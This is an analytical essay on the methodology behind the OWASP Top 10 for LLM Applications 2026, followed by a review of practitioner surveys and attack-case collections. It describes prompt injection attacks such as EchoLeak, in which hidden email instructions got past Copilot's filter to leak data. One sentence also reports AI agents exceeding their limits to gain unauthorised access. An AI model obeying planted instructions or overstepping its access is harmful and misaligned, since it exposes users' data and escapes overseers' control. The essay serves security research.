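The models' consensus classified 2,394 of the 6,639 records (36%) as out of scope. At least 2,052 of these must be security records, because the corpus has only 342 AI-harm records. Many are probably ordinary software bugs that happened to match a keyword. Lambros and Wilson describe the out-of-scope records as real harms from AI that involve no flaw in an LLM, such as facial recognition that misidentifies people, but that description can fit at most 342 of them.

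The explanation for weaponised LLM abuse has the same problem. Lambros and Wilson attribute this candidate's 863 records to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation. But at least 521 of the records are security records, and vulnerability databases rarely report deepfakes. Some of these security records may describe software that criminals could misuse, and others may be mislabelled.

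A second statement in the study seems to contradict the figure of 2,394. Lambros and Wilson write that the base classifier, whose labels they counted, never answers "out of scope", yet by that figure it gave more than a third of the records that label.

Lambros and Wilson describe a repository in which one set of files gives each record an entry with a confidence rating and a reason, and another file holds the three models' votes. The base classifier probably produced the first set, and the 2,394 come from the votes. But their glossary confuses the two by describing "the classifier" as three models that can vote for "out of scope". A reader who takes it literally will think that the irrelevant records had been removed before the counting started.

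In the answer key, 38% of records belong in no entry. If the base classifier puts every record into an entry, at most 62% of its labels can be right on a similar sample, so some entries must have much lower precision than the 93% for prompt injection.

Incident counts can be corrected for low precision if somebody has measured it. When a hand check finds a web server bug filed under misinformation, the estimated precision for that entry falls, and so does its estimated count. Lambros and Wilson checked security records this way but never measured precision for the AI-harm records, so the model started from a prior that assumes almost nothing about it. If 100 harm records have a certain label, the label could be correct for 10 of them or for 90.

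This gap affects misinformation most, because its incident count relies heavily on the harm records. The entry also overlaps with two other candidates, weaponised LLM abuse and cross-modal safety bypass (getting around a model's safeguards through images, audio or video). A deepfake video of a politician could go under any of the three. Lambros and Wilson found that even human reviewers struggled to tell these categories apart, so the count for each depends partly on which label the models tend to assign.

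### Why one label per incident is a problem

The deepfake is hard to classify because the categories are vague. Other incidents are clear but fit two entries, because one entry describes the cause and the other describes the effect.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good example. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that an attacker needed to send only one specially written email. Hidden instructions in the email got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection, and Copilot could then leak private data without the victim clicking anything. *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2025) quotes Microsoft's advisory, which in one sentence gives "AI command injection" as the cause and information disclosure as the effect. There was no evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

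EchoLeak could correctly be counted under prompt injection, by its cause, or under sensitive information disclosure, by its effect, but it can have only one label in the corpus.

A single record hardly matters in a corpus of 6,639, but this type of flaw is common. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen similar attacks on a dozen products. In each, planted instructions made an LLM put private data into a link that sent it to the attacker. If the models classified all of these by effect, none would count as prompt injection.

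Readers can't easily find out how the models classified EchoLeak, if it is in the corpus at all. Lambros and Wilson replaced the CVE numbers with their own identifiers, so readers would have to search the descriptions, and 497 of the labelled records have no published text. But they report that the base classifier puts too many records under sensitive information disclosure. If it tends to classify records by effect, that would help explain the excess.

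The 93% precision for prompt injection doesn't rule this out, because precision measures how many records with the label deserve it, not how many prompt injections were given other labels. Recall is supposed to measure that, but the answer key also has only one label per record. If its author labeled a case like EchoLeak as disclosure, the calculation treats that label as correct and doesn't count the case as a missed prompt injection.

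The choice can matter a lot. Shifat and colleagues gave 37 of their 100 advisories more than one label. Prompt injection applied to 18 advisories. Ten of these also involved improper output handling, and ten involved excessive agency. Seven involved both, so at least 13 of the 18 had a second label. In a typical case, an attacker's prompt changed what the model passed to a tool, and the tool ran the attacker's command because nothing checked the model's output.

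If each advisory keeps only one label, prompt injection could count anywhere from five to 18 times, depending on which label is kept. The count for unbounded consumption would vary much less, because at least 13 of its 17 advisories had no other label. The two entries are nearly level when every label counts, but a rule that always prefers the label for the effect could make unbounded consumption look more than twice as common as prompt injection.

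Lambros has come to a similar view of his own data. In RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026), he calls the low agreement between the vote and the incidents "partly a measurement artifact" and says the categories don't match.

Allowing several labels per incident would help, but the labels would then have to be weighted. An incident with three labels could add one to each of three entries, which favours entries that usually occur in combination, or a third to each, which penalises them. Recording the cause and the effect separately would be cleaner. EchoLeak would then count once in a ranking of how attackers get in and once in a ranking of what they do when they succeed. OWASP would have to decide which of its ten entries belong in which ranking.

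## What the incident test found and what it proves

Lambros and Wilson found only weak agreement between the 2026 vote and their incident counts. They measured it with weighted kappa, a relative of the kappa that Shifat and colleagues used to compare two people's labels. The weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

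Suppose two groups each sort nine risks into a top, middle and bottom third. They put five risks in the same third (no penalty), two in neighbouring thirds (a penalty of 1 each) and two in opposite thirds (a penalty of 2 each). The total disagreement is 2 + 4 = 6. If one group had sorted at random, the average disagreement would be 8, so weighted kappa is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25.

The agreement score between the voters' order and the incident order was 0.20, which means that the two orders disagreed about a fifth less than unrelated orders would. The 90% interval runs from −0.16, slightly more disagreement than chance, to 0.57, fairly good agreement. The study therefore can't show whether the voters' order reflects how often incidents happen. The interval is wide because only 17 of the 20 candidates had a usable incident count, and most of those could plausibly move ten or more places in the incident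 order.

### Where the vote and the incidents agree

Sensitive information disclosure is near the top of both rankings, and three candidates that did not get their own entry on the published list are near the bottom of both.

Some of the list's supporters name a different risk as the clearest agreement. In OWASP's press release, Michael Bargury of the agent security company Zenity named excessive agency. Invicti names both risks in its guide, first calling disclosure the one entry with full agreement and later saying excessive agency has the clearest agreement. Lambros and Wilson don't include excessive agency among the agreements they consider safest to act on.

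Even the agreement on disclosure may be partly due to misclassification. The researchers counted labels from the base classifier, which puts too many records in the disclosure category. If it labels an injection attack that ends in a data leak as disclosure, it moves disclosure up towards its rank in the vote and prompt injection down, away from its rank. The same error could then explain both the best match and one of the worst mismatches.

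### Five large disagreements

For each of these five candidates, there was a greater than 83% chance that the vote and the incidents put it in different thirds of the ranking.

| Candidate | Vote (plausible range) | Incidents (plausible range) | Places in both ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) | None |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) | None |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) | 6–7 |
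| MCP tool interface exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) | 6–9 |
| Weaponised LLM abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) | 13–15 |

Only the first two are clear disagreements. The ranges for the other three overlap, so the two rankings could be closer than the middle values suggest.

Lambros and Wilson think memory poisoning and MCP exploitation have few recorded incidents because they are new. If the threats are new and growing, the incident dates should show more records each month. But the classifier may also be missing them. OWASP's agent project had separately collected and labelled 46 incidents involving AI agents, and when Lambros and Wilson classified these, they reproduced only 26% of the labels, or about 12. They call this modest corroboration. The result is better than guessing among 20 candidates, which would match about 5%, but the method still misses about three-quarters of the labels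 on agent incidents, so it is a poor way to measure how common agent risks are.

The disagreement over weaponised LLM abuse is mainly about scope. Lambros and Wilson suggest that voters ranked it low because it describes harm done with AI, while the list covers weaknesses in applications. In that case, the voters and the incident counts could both be right, and more data would not make them agree.

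### Why prompt injection ranks 12th by incidents

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP wrote that prompt injection would not make the top ten on raw incidents alone. The evidence doesn't establish this, since prompt injection could plausibly rank as high as fourth. It would also have been on the published list whatever its rank, because the working group had left out or merged all ten candidates that weren't on the 2025 list.

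OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is a plausible partial explanation, because a company that blocks an injection has nothing to report, and attacks are harder to carry out when defenders expect them.

The explanation that good defences lower a risk's incident count has several problems. About 95% of the records come from vulnerability databases, which mostly list flaws. Good defences reduce successful attacks, but people who work hard on a type of flaw also find and publish more examples of it. Web developers have defended against cross-site scripting for many years, and it still came first in MITRE's ranking of CVEs for 2025. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet sensitive information disclosure is near the top by incidents. OWASP would have to explain why defence lowers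 the count for one risk and not the other.

Some of OWASP's supporters describe the defences as weak. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Invicti repeats the explanation that defences keep the count low, but calls injection through images, audio and video "mostly undefended". If the explanation is right, these undefended forms should be comparatively common in the records, which someone could check. Wilson could reply that the defences that work are outside the model, such as limits on what an assistant may do. That is reasonable, but it still needs evidence that systems with such limits have fewer incidents.

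The most obvious rival explanation is that the classifier labeled prompt injections by their effects. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by a Japanese IT company, quotes an example from OWASP's own prompt injection entry. An attacker plants text in a support ticket or issue tracker, and an LLM that reads it uses its owner's permissions to copy out code or dump a database. Someone limited to one label could reasonably choose sensitive information disclosure instead of prompt injection.

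OWASP has also drawn a diagram that separates causes from effects. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language overview, describes its three rings. The outer ring contains entry points for an attack, the middle ring contains weaknesses that make an attack worse, and the centre contains the final harm. The middle ring includes hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, excessive agency and improper output handling. A single attack can pass through all three rings, but it has only one label in the incident corpus.

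Another possibility is that many injections never get a CVE. If a chatbot sometimes obeys instructions hidden on a web page, the company that runs it may adjust the model without publishing anything.

Victims may also not notice an injection, or not report it. A new European law will improve reporting only a little. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is ...*, reports that since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn national authorities when attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. The law doesn't govern how a company deploys an agent, so an injection that succeeds because an assistant had too many permissions may not have to be reported. Under-reporting can explain the rank only if victims report injections less often than other incidents.

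Finally, voters may know that injections are uncommon but still rank them first because the successful ones do so much damage. These explanations can all be partly true, and testing each one would require different data.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Teams defend well | Many attempts and few successes, with more successes where defences are weak | Logs of blocked and successful attacks on similar systems with different defences |
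| The classifier counted effects | Prompt injection rises sharply when people label causes separately | The existing records, labelled again by cause and by effect |
| Many injections get no CVE | AI companies fix many flaws without a public record | The companies' bug reports and repair logs |
| Victims report injections less | Injections are more common in private records than in public ones | Case files from insurers and incident response firms |
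| Injections are rare but severe | Few incidents, with high losses in each | Losses per incident |

The second explanation has the most support so far. Most of the prompt injection advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled also fitted another entry, and Lambros himself now blames the low agreement partly on measurement. This explanation is also the easiest to test, because it needs no new incidents. Researchers could use a dataset such as *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, which maps incidents to both OWASP's entries and MITRE ATLAS attack techniques, to count how many incidents that involve an injection technique have an OWASP label other than prompt injection.

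The defence explanation may still be right, but as it stands, any count would fit the vote, since a high one would show the risk directly and a low one could be put down to defences hiding it. Until someone measures the defences, OWASP can't use the low count as evidence that the risk belongs in first place.

### Why misinformation ranks second

Misinformation has the widest gap between the vote and the incidents, with a 99% chance that the two disagree. OWASP concluded that voters underestimate how often misinformation causes trouble. It argues that applications increasingly act on what a model writes, so a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action. Invicti called the entry's rise of two places "probably still conservative" and gave the example of an assistant that reports a nonexistent software flaw and wastes three hours of an engineer's time.

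Lambros and Wilson say misinformation ranks high because the AI-harm database contains many deepfakes and much AI-generated disinformation. In those cases, somebody deliberately used AI, often an image or video generator, to make false content. Developers may be underestimating the danger of an LLM's unintentional errors, but most of the incidents aren't evidence of that. Lambros and Wilson are more careful about this than OWASP. They warn that the 99% measures how sure they are of the disagreement, not how underrated the risk is.

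The number also depends on the weakest measurements in the study. Nobody checked the precision of the harm labels. For 16 of the 20 entries, the researchers hadn't directly measured recall on the harm records, so they started from the assumption that the classifier finds only about 1% of cases. This raises the estimated number of incidents, so the assumption, which they call conservative, is conservative only about the classifier.

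The correction formula from the previous section shows how strong the effect could be. With 50% precision and 1% recall, each harm record counts as 0.5/0.01 = 50 incidents. A security record with 93% precision and 60% recall (an invented figure) counts as 1.55. Ten harm records would outweigh 300 well-measured security records. The actual model uses a range of values for each entry rather than one, which reduces this effect. But if misinformation is one of the 16 entries, its second place may be largely due to the precision and recall assumed for harm records.

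There were only 342 harm records, so two people could read them all in several days and separate cases in which a model's false answer misled someone from cases in which a person used AI to deceive. Misinformation should fall far down the ranking if most of the cases are deliberate deception, but if most are false answers from a model, OWASP has good reason to warn its voters about it.

Chatbots often give wrong answers, and people rarely report them unless they make the news. The true number of cases could be far higher than for any other entry, but most do almost no harm, so even a perfect count would be hard to use.

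### Blending the vote with the incidents

OWASP gave the vote a weight of 75% and the incidents 25%. It first had to put them on a common scale, because a place in a vote and a number of incidents are in different units. It used z-scores:

z = (value − average) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how spread out the values are. A z-score of 1 is one standard deviation above the average, whatever the units. The table gives an invented example with five risks. Vote ranks have their signs reversed so that a higher score always means a more important risk.

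| Risk | Vote rank | Vote z | Incidents | Incident z | Blended score | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1.41 | 20 | −1.41 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 0.71 | 100 | 1.41 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 0.00 | 40 | −0.71 | −0.18 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 4 | −0.71 | 60 | 0.00 | −0.53 | 4 |
| Misinformation | 5 | −1.41 | 80 | 0.71 | −0.88 | 5 |

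For prompt injection, the calculation is 0.75 × 1.41 + 0.25 × (−1.41) = 0.71. It has the fewest incidents of the five but drops only one place. Misinformation has the second most incidents but stays last.

The real calculation repeats this 16,000 times, each time with one plausible set of incident rates and one plausible version of the vote, which gives each risk a range of places in the ranking. When a narrower candidate had been merged into a broader one, its incidents counted toward the broader one's total.

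These weights keep the final order close to the vote. Even if the incident scores had no relation to the vote, the blended scores would still have a correlation with it of 0.75/√(0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.95. So a close match between the final list and the vote doesn't show that the incidents support the voters' ranking.

The incident data had no weight for the three entries without a usable count: data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, and vector and embedding weaknesses. Its average weight across the ten entries was therefore 17.5%. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth on the vote alone, so its rise is not evidence of how often it happens.

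Scoring an entry on the vote alone when it has no usable incident data slightly raises the scores of popular entries and lowers those of unpopular ones. For example, an entry one standard deviation above average in the vote scores 1.00 on the vote alone, but 0.75 if it also has an average number of incidents.

A low weight for the incidents makes sense because the counts are so uncertain, but OWASP's leaders chose 25% by judgement. Publishing the ranking at weights of 10%, 25% and 50% would show which positions depend on that choice.

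### Three tiers and ten published places

Lambros and Wilson decided that their results supported three tiers but no complete order.

| Tier | Entries | How often they reached the top |
|---|---|---|
| Leading pair | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure | Top three in 99% and 95% of the calculations |
| Middle | Excessive agency; supply chain; data and model poisoning | Overlapping ranges |
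| Tail | Unbounded consumption | Top five in about a third |
| Tail | Misinformation; hidden context exposure; vector and embedding weaknesses; improper output handling | Top five in under 5% for each |

Lambros and Wilson don't say which of the top two entries should rank first. The z-score method puts prompt injection first, while a simpler method that uses only the ranks, not the gaps between scores, puts sensitive information disclosure first. The two methods' orders have a Kendall's tau of about 0.87. For ten entries without ties, this means that three of the 45 pairs changed order, the leading pair and two others, although Lambros and Wilson say that the methods disagree only at the top.

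The published list still numbers the last four entries from seventh to tenth. Lambros and Wilson call this order a matter of presentation because their calculations can't separate the four. But the numbering affects how people read the list. Constantin's article leads with the fall of improper output handling "from fifth to last". The results support its fall out of the top five, but not its placement behind misinformation, which OWASP placed seventh. A company that drops its output handling tests because the risk is now tenth would be relying on a difference the researchers don't defend.

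Eric concludes from OWASP's ring diagram that there is no standard choice of which of the ten entries to fix first, because each team has to decide which kind of harm its system can least tolerate. For the last four entries, that decision is a better guide to priority than the published numbers.

### How the study relates to the official list

Lambros and Wilson call their paper an exploratory analysis by two members of the working group. They write that it isn't the official OWASP release, doesn't represent OWASP, and "does not set or supersede the official list". They ran the analysis while OWASP was preparing the 2026 edition, using the working group's pre-publication ranking. Where the paper and the published document overlap, they treat the published document as the authority.

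The study and the published list use the same vote, incident records and weights. According to the paper, the ten published entries follow its tiers, but this doesn't confirm the list because both are based on the same data. The only real test in the study is the comparison between the vote and the incidents before they were combined, which found a weak agreement of 0.20.

OWASP's leaders mainly advise assuming that attackers will fool the model and limiting what it can then do. ReversingLabs reports that they now consider this advice backed by evidence for the first time. The advice is probably good, but the study didn't test it. The study counted incidents by type, and nobody compared the harm to systems built this way with the harm to other systems.

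### What the robustness test tested

Lambros and Wilson write in their abstract that the expert ranking is "nonetheless robust". They base this on a comparison of the base classifier with four other language models, which relabelled an evaluation set. They decided before running the models that a model had to beat the base classifier on balanced accuracy and pass a significance test to count as better.

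| Classifier | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base classifier | 0.863 |
| Llama 405B | 0.744 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.733 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 |
| Mistral Large | 0.691 |

Balanced accuracy gives rare categories as much weight as common ones, so a classifier can't score well by always choosing the most common label. In the paper, the score for guessing is about 0.5. With 20 categories and one guess per record, guessing would give an average recall of only about 0.05, so the researchers probably scored each category as a yes-or-no question. In that case, the score is the average of the share of records in the category that the classifier accepts and the share of records outside it that the classifier rejects. Rejecting records that don't belong to a rare category is easy. If a classifier correctly rejects 98% of them, a score of 0.863 means that it finds about 75% of the records that do belong,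 and 0.744 means about 51%.

All four models did worse than the base classifier by the chosen measure. Three of them (Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek) had supplied the votes that the human annotator saw while writing the answer key. This should have helped them, since the key may be biased towards their labels, so the base classifier's result is somewhat more impressive than it looks. But because none of the four did better, the test didn't show whether a better classifier would change the ranking, which was its purpose. The models came out in 2024 and 2025, so they were old by August 2026, although Lambros and Wilson call them frontier models.

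The researchers also compared the base classifier's ranking of the categories with the answer key's and found a Spearman correlation of 0.918. It rose to 0.971 after they adjusted the key to match the mix of categories in the whole corpus. Both values are high, but if the comparison covered all 20 candidates, a correlation of 0.918 still allows a typical error of about 2.3 places, which is enough to reorder much of a top ten.

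The order of the categories is also easier to get right than the individual labels. The four models had much lower balanced accuracy than the base classifier, but their orders were about as good. Llama's correlation with the key was 0.001 higher than the base classifier's and Mistral's was 0.012 lower, both well within the margin of error. If a few categories are much larger than the rest, a classifier can make many mistakes and still put the categories in the right order.

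Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that the base classifier found none of the records that belong in no category, while one of the other models found 49% of them. They say this changes some of the counts but not their order. However, they judge the order by an answer key that one annotator wrote, and they used the same key to measure the classifier's errors. They avoided some of this circularity by testing corrections on records they had not used to calculate them, but that test can't reveal a category that the annotator misunderstood throughout.

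The tests therefore support the modest claim that, if the answer key is right, the base classifier puts the categories in roughly the right order and four older models would not have done noticeably better. This helps in judging the incident counts but not the expert vote. The 29 experts' votes stay the same however a computer sorts the incidents, so the vote would look "robust" even if every rank in it were wrong.

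Testing the vote would mean changing the voters or the question. To test the blended list, OWASP could vary the weights or drop one database at a time. The comparison between the z-score and rank methods was a test of this kind, and the two methods ranked different risks first.

### Reactions since publication

Outsiders could cheaply repeat much of the analysis because the code, the answer key and the text of 6,142 records are public. A researcher could label the records again with a current model and see whether prompt injection stays near 12th place. The reactions in ReversingLabs, Invicti's guide and Constantin's article rely mainly on OWASP's figures and don't include any such recalculation.

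Practitioners have objected to parts of the list for other reasons. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he was sceptical about the rank of excessive agency. He thinks an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own faults, so restricting it could make it less secure. This is an argument about the remedy, and it would apply equally at any rank.

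Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, thinks the vote and the incidents differ because the vote shows what practitioners worry about and the incidents show what has caused harm in the real world. He is right about the vote, but most of the incident records describe flaws that someone found and reported, and many of those may never have harmed anyone.

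## What practitioners report and what collections of real attacks show

Most of the incident records behind the 2026 list describe flaws that somebody found, and the voters were followers of OWASP. Other researchers have looked for evidence outside OWASP, some by asking people who build or run machine learning systems which attacks they fear and which they have suffered, and others by collecting cases of attacks on real systems.

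### Interviews at 28 organisations

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each organisation they spoke to a developer who built models and to whoever was responsible for security, though sometimes one person did both jobs. They went through a list of 11 attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most.

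Data poisoning came first with ten votes, followed by model theft with six. Adversarial examples, which BIML ranked first in the same year, got only two. Nobody chose attacks on the supply chain or on software dependencies. (The votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, and the paper doesn't explain the extra one.) Because each organisation could choose only one attack, the results don't show which attacks came second. Most of the organisations could have considered adversarial examples the second-worst attack without changing the vote count.

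The interviewees also knew little about the attacks they were choosing between. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One security analyst said their company's main threats were phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Someone who first hears about 11 attacks in an interview will probably pick one that is easy to picture.

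In 2020, the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed worried most about poisoning. Kumar and colleagues suggest this was because of the fame of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse. One financial company mentioned Tay when it explained its worries. The interviewers all worked for Microsoft, which may also have brought Tay to mind. Kumar and colleagues do not report how many of the organisations had been attacked.

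### A survey of 139 practitioners

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked practitioners about attacks they had experienced as well as attacks they feared. They recruited 139 unpaid respondents through their own contacts and by messaging members of online communities for machine learning practitioners. Nine of the people they approached looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant to them, so the sample probably leans towards people already interested in security.

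The questionnaire first asked for the most pressing security challenges, without naming any attack. Respondents mentioned data problems, such as leaks or difficulties in sharing data safely, 52 times and ordinary security, such as access control, 35 times. They named poisoning seven times, evasion three times and model theft once. Later they read a short description of each attack and rated its relevance, and poisoning was again the most feared. Their unprompted answers were mostly about data problems and ordinary security, but the ratings alone would suggest that they worry mainly about attacks on models.

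One attack in the questionnaire was made up. It supposedly hid a pattern in the training data that would delete the model after training. Some respondents rated it highly relevant, although the group as a whole rated it clearly below the real attacks. The ratings therefore contain some information, but a few people will rate an attack as relevant just because it sounds serious.

When the researchers asked whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, 24 respondents (17.3%) said yes. Few of them described an attack on machine learning.

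| What they described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Ordinary attack, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Nothing specific | 9 |

The five evasion and poisoning cases are 3.6% of the sample. Two of the evasion cases concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Without those two, the share is about 2%. If all nine vague replies referred to genuine attacks on models, adding them to the original five would raise the share to 10%. All three shares are well below 17.3%, the figure that people are most likely to quote.

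In one of the poisoning cases, a partner company's employees who labeled the training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they felt threatened by automation. No hacker was involved, whereas OWASP's machine learning draft describes a hypothetical attacker who bribes such workers.

### Surveys published in 2025 and 2026

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, too few to rank attacks. They recruited participants through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni network, so the answers may be older than the paper's date suggests. Participants with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. The researchers found no such link for a background in machine learning itself, but the result for work experience only just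 missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and a sample this small can't rule out a link.

IBM's annual study of data breaches is much larger. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries it out, and IBM, which sells security services, pays for it and analyses the results. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*. The organisations came from 16 countries and 17 industries, and the researchers worked from interviews, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

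In the study's 2025 edition, 13% of organisations had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, according to IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025). The law firm blog Alston Privacy reports that the figure rose to 21% a year later, which fits with companies using more AI. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach of some kind, so the share among all companies is probably lower. The headline of IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) refers to a different category, breaches in which criminals used AI, mostly for deepfakes and malware, against any sort of target.

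ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports that supply chain compromise, including compromised apps and plug-ins, was the most common cause of AI security incidents in 2025, at 30%. None of the organisations interviewed in 2020 had picked the supply chain as its worst threat. IBM's category is broader than the one in the interviews, and companies now build on other people's models far more than they did then. Still, anyone who planned five years of defences around the 2020 votes would have neglected what became the most common cause.

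In IBM's figures for 2026, model inversion was the costliest type of attack on AI, with an average loss of $6.07 million, followed by prompt injection at $5.89 million. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million. About 126 of the 602 organisations had an AI breach, and each type of attack can have affected only some of them, so the $180,000 gap between the top two means little. But the figures give some indication of severity, which the incident counts for the 2026 LLM list left out. They also give some support to voters who rank prompt injection first because it does so much damage.

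### Why people fear attacks they have not suffered

Practitioners may fear an attack because of the harm it would do, even if it is too rare or too hard to notice for them to have experienced it. For example, a bank can reasonably fear model inversion most without ever having seen a case, because one successful attack could expose its customers' data.

Practitioners' concern about attacks also depends on what their company does with its models. In the survey of 139 practitioners, those who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders could not access the training data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* and found that academic research often assumes attackers have access to information that they rarely have in practice. They also found that each of the six most studied attacks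 was possible against some of the systems in use. An average rating across companies therefore combines answers from practitioners whose systems are exposed to an attack and practitioners whose systems are not.

Low awareness distorts practitioners' answers about which attacks they fear and which they have experienced. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reviews an earlier study in which almost two-thirds of practitioners rated security as important, yet 24% had heard of none of the four attacks the interviewers named. Someone who has never heard of membership inference is unlikely to fear it and can't report having suffered it. Low awareness lowers the counts for obscure attacks more than for famous ones such as poisoning, so it changes the order of the ranking as well as the totals.

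In the 2022 survey, the 40 people who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about every real attack than other respondents, but they were not significantly more likely to have experienced one. Learning about attacks may have made them worry, or they may have learned about attacks because they were already worried. Either way, specialists will report more concern in surveys than ordinary developers, even if attackers target both groups equally.

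Some respondents also couldn't tell an attack from a fault. Six people who considered evasion relevant didn't think of it as a security problem, and one put it down to overfitting. When a model misreads a road sign, the error looks the same from the outside whether someone altered the sign or the model was just inaccurate.

### How a case gets into a collection

Collections of cases avoid some of these problems, because somebody has at least written down what happened. But each collection has its own rule for which cases to include.

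The idea behind MITRE ATLAS goes back to the 2020 interviews. Kumar and colleagues proposed that researchers who publish a new attack on machine learning should register it in MITRE's existing catalogue of cyberattacks, so that security analysts could look up both kinds of attack in one place. MITRE then built ATLAS with Microsoft and other companies. Its case studies include attacks by criminals and tests by researchers. MITRE labels each one as an incident or an exercise, so readers can tell them apart, but the total number of case studies includes both.

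The AI Incident Database records cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, whether or not an attacker was involved. Journalists, users and researchers submit the reports, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), which also notes that the database includes harms such as discrimination and misinformation. The database is better suited to recording harm to people than to counting attacks, because an attack that a company stopped, or one that only cost the company money, is less likely to be reported.

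OWASP volunteers occasionally publish round-ups of recent exploits, which can be crimes or researchers' demonstrations, and match them to entries on the LLM list. They pick cases that readers can learn from, so the number of cases under an entry partly reflects how instructive those cases are. The round-ups also start from OWASP's own categories, so they are poor evidence of whether those categories are right.

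Some recent cases don't fit well in any of the three. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) mentions incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The victims suffered break-ins that no human attacker directed. The researchers distinguish safety, which protects people from an AI system, from security, which protects the system from attackers. A collection that applied this distinction strictly would not count these cases as security incidents.

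### What Tidjon and Khomh counted

In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) compiled what they describe as 89 real-world attack scenarios. These were all 15 case studies then in ATLAS, 60 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and 14 academic papers.

The total of 89 is misleading because it includes 60 database records that the researchers found by searching for the word "attack". When they read these records, they found that only 13 involved a technique known from MITRE's catalogues, and merging duplicates left eight. The tables therefore cover 37 scenarios: 15 from ATLAS, eight from the database and 14 from papers.

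Even the eight cases are a mixed group. They include a pro-Russian network of fake social media accounts, criminals who cloned a company director's voice to steal $35 million, and poachers who got past a wildlife park's high-tech security and killed four rhinos. They also include the theft of $50 million from The DAO, a cryptocurrency fund, for which the researchers name no machine learning model. Two cases involve researchers who fooled Tesla's driving software, and they seem to describe the same work. Only the poaching case comes close to criminals evading someone else's model.

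Tidjon and Khomh then broke each scenario into stages, using MITRE's terms. The most common was "ML attack staging", in which the attacker prepares altered data or trains a copy of the target model. It appeared in 30 of the 37 scenarios, while harm to the target, which MITRE calls impact, appeared in 21. But all 14 academic papers include attack staging because they are about designing such attacks, so the count reflects how researchers work as much as how criminals do.

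In the second half of the study, the researchers looked for flaws in software. They started with 854 machine learning repositories (online stores of program code), of which 845 were popular GitHub projects and nine came from a database of Python packages. They searched the GitHub discussions for security terms and discarded those with no usable information, which left 11 of the 845 projects. The results cover these 11 and the nine from the Python database, for a total of 20 repositories and 226 CVEs.

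The most common flaws were denial of service, which here mostly means that bad input crashes the program, and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. Programmers have known about both for decades. TensorFlow had more CVEs than any other GitHub project, but the researchers point out that this may be because its makers report flaws more diligently.

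Many of the study's attack scenarios involve altered images or copied models, while its CVEs are ordinary bugs. Evasion would therefore rank near the top of a list based only on the scenarios but would hardly appear in one based only on the CVEs.

### The classic attacks compared

The table compares the attacks people feared in 2020, those they had suffered by 2022 and those in ATLAS in 2022. The last column sorts the 15 case studies by main attack, based on their titles and the stages in Tidjon and Khomh.

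| Attack | Votes for most harmful, 2020 | Cases suffered, 2022 survey | ATLAS case studies, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, including backdoors | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Model theft | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Model inversion | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Membership inference | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Evasion | 2 | 3 | 10 |

(The remaining ATLAS case is a misconfiguration at the facial recognition company Clearview AI. In at least one of the evasion cases, the attackers also copied the target's model first.)

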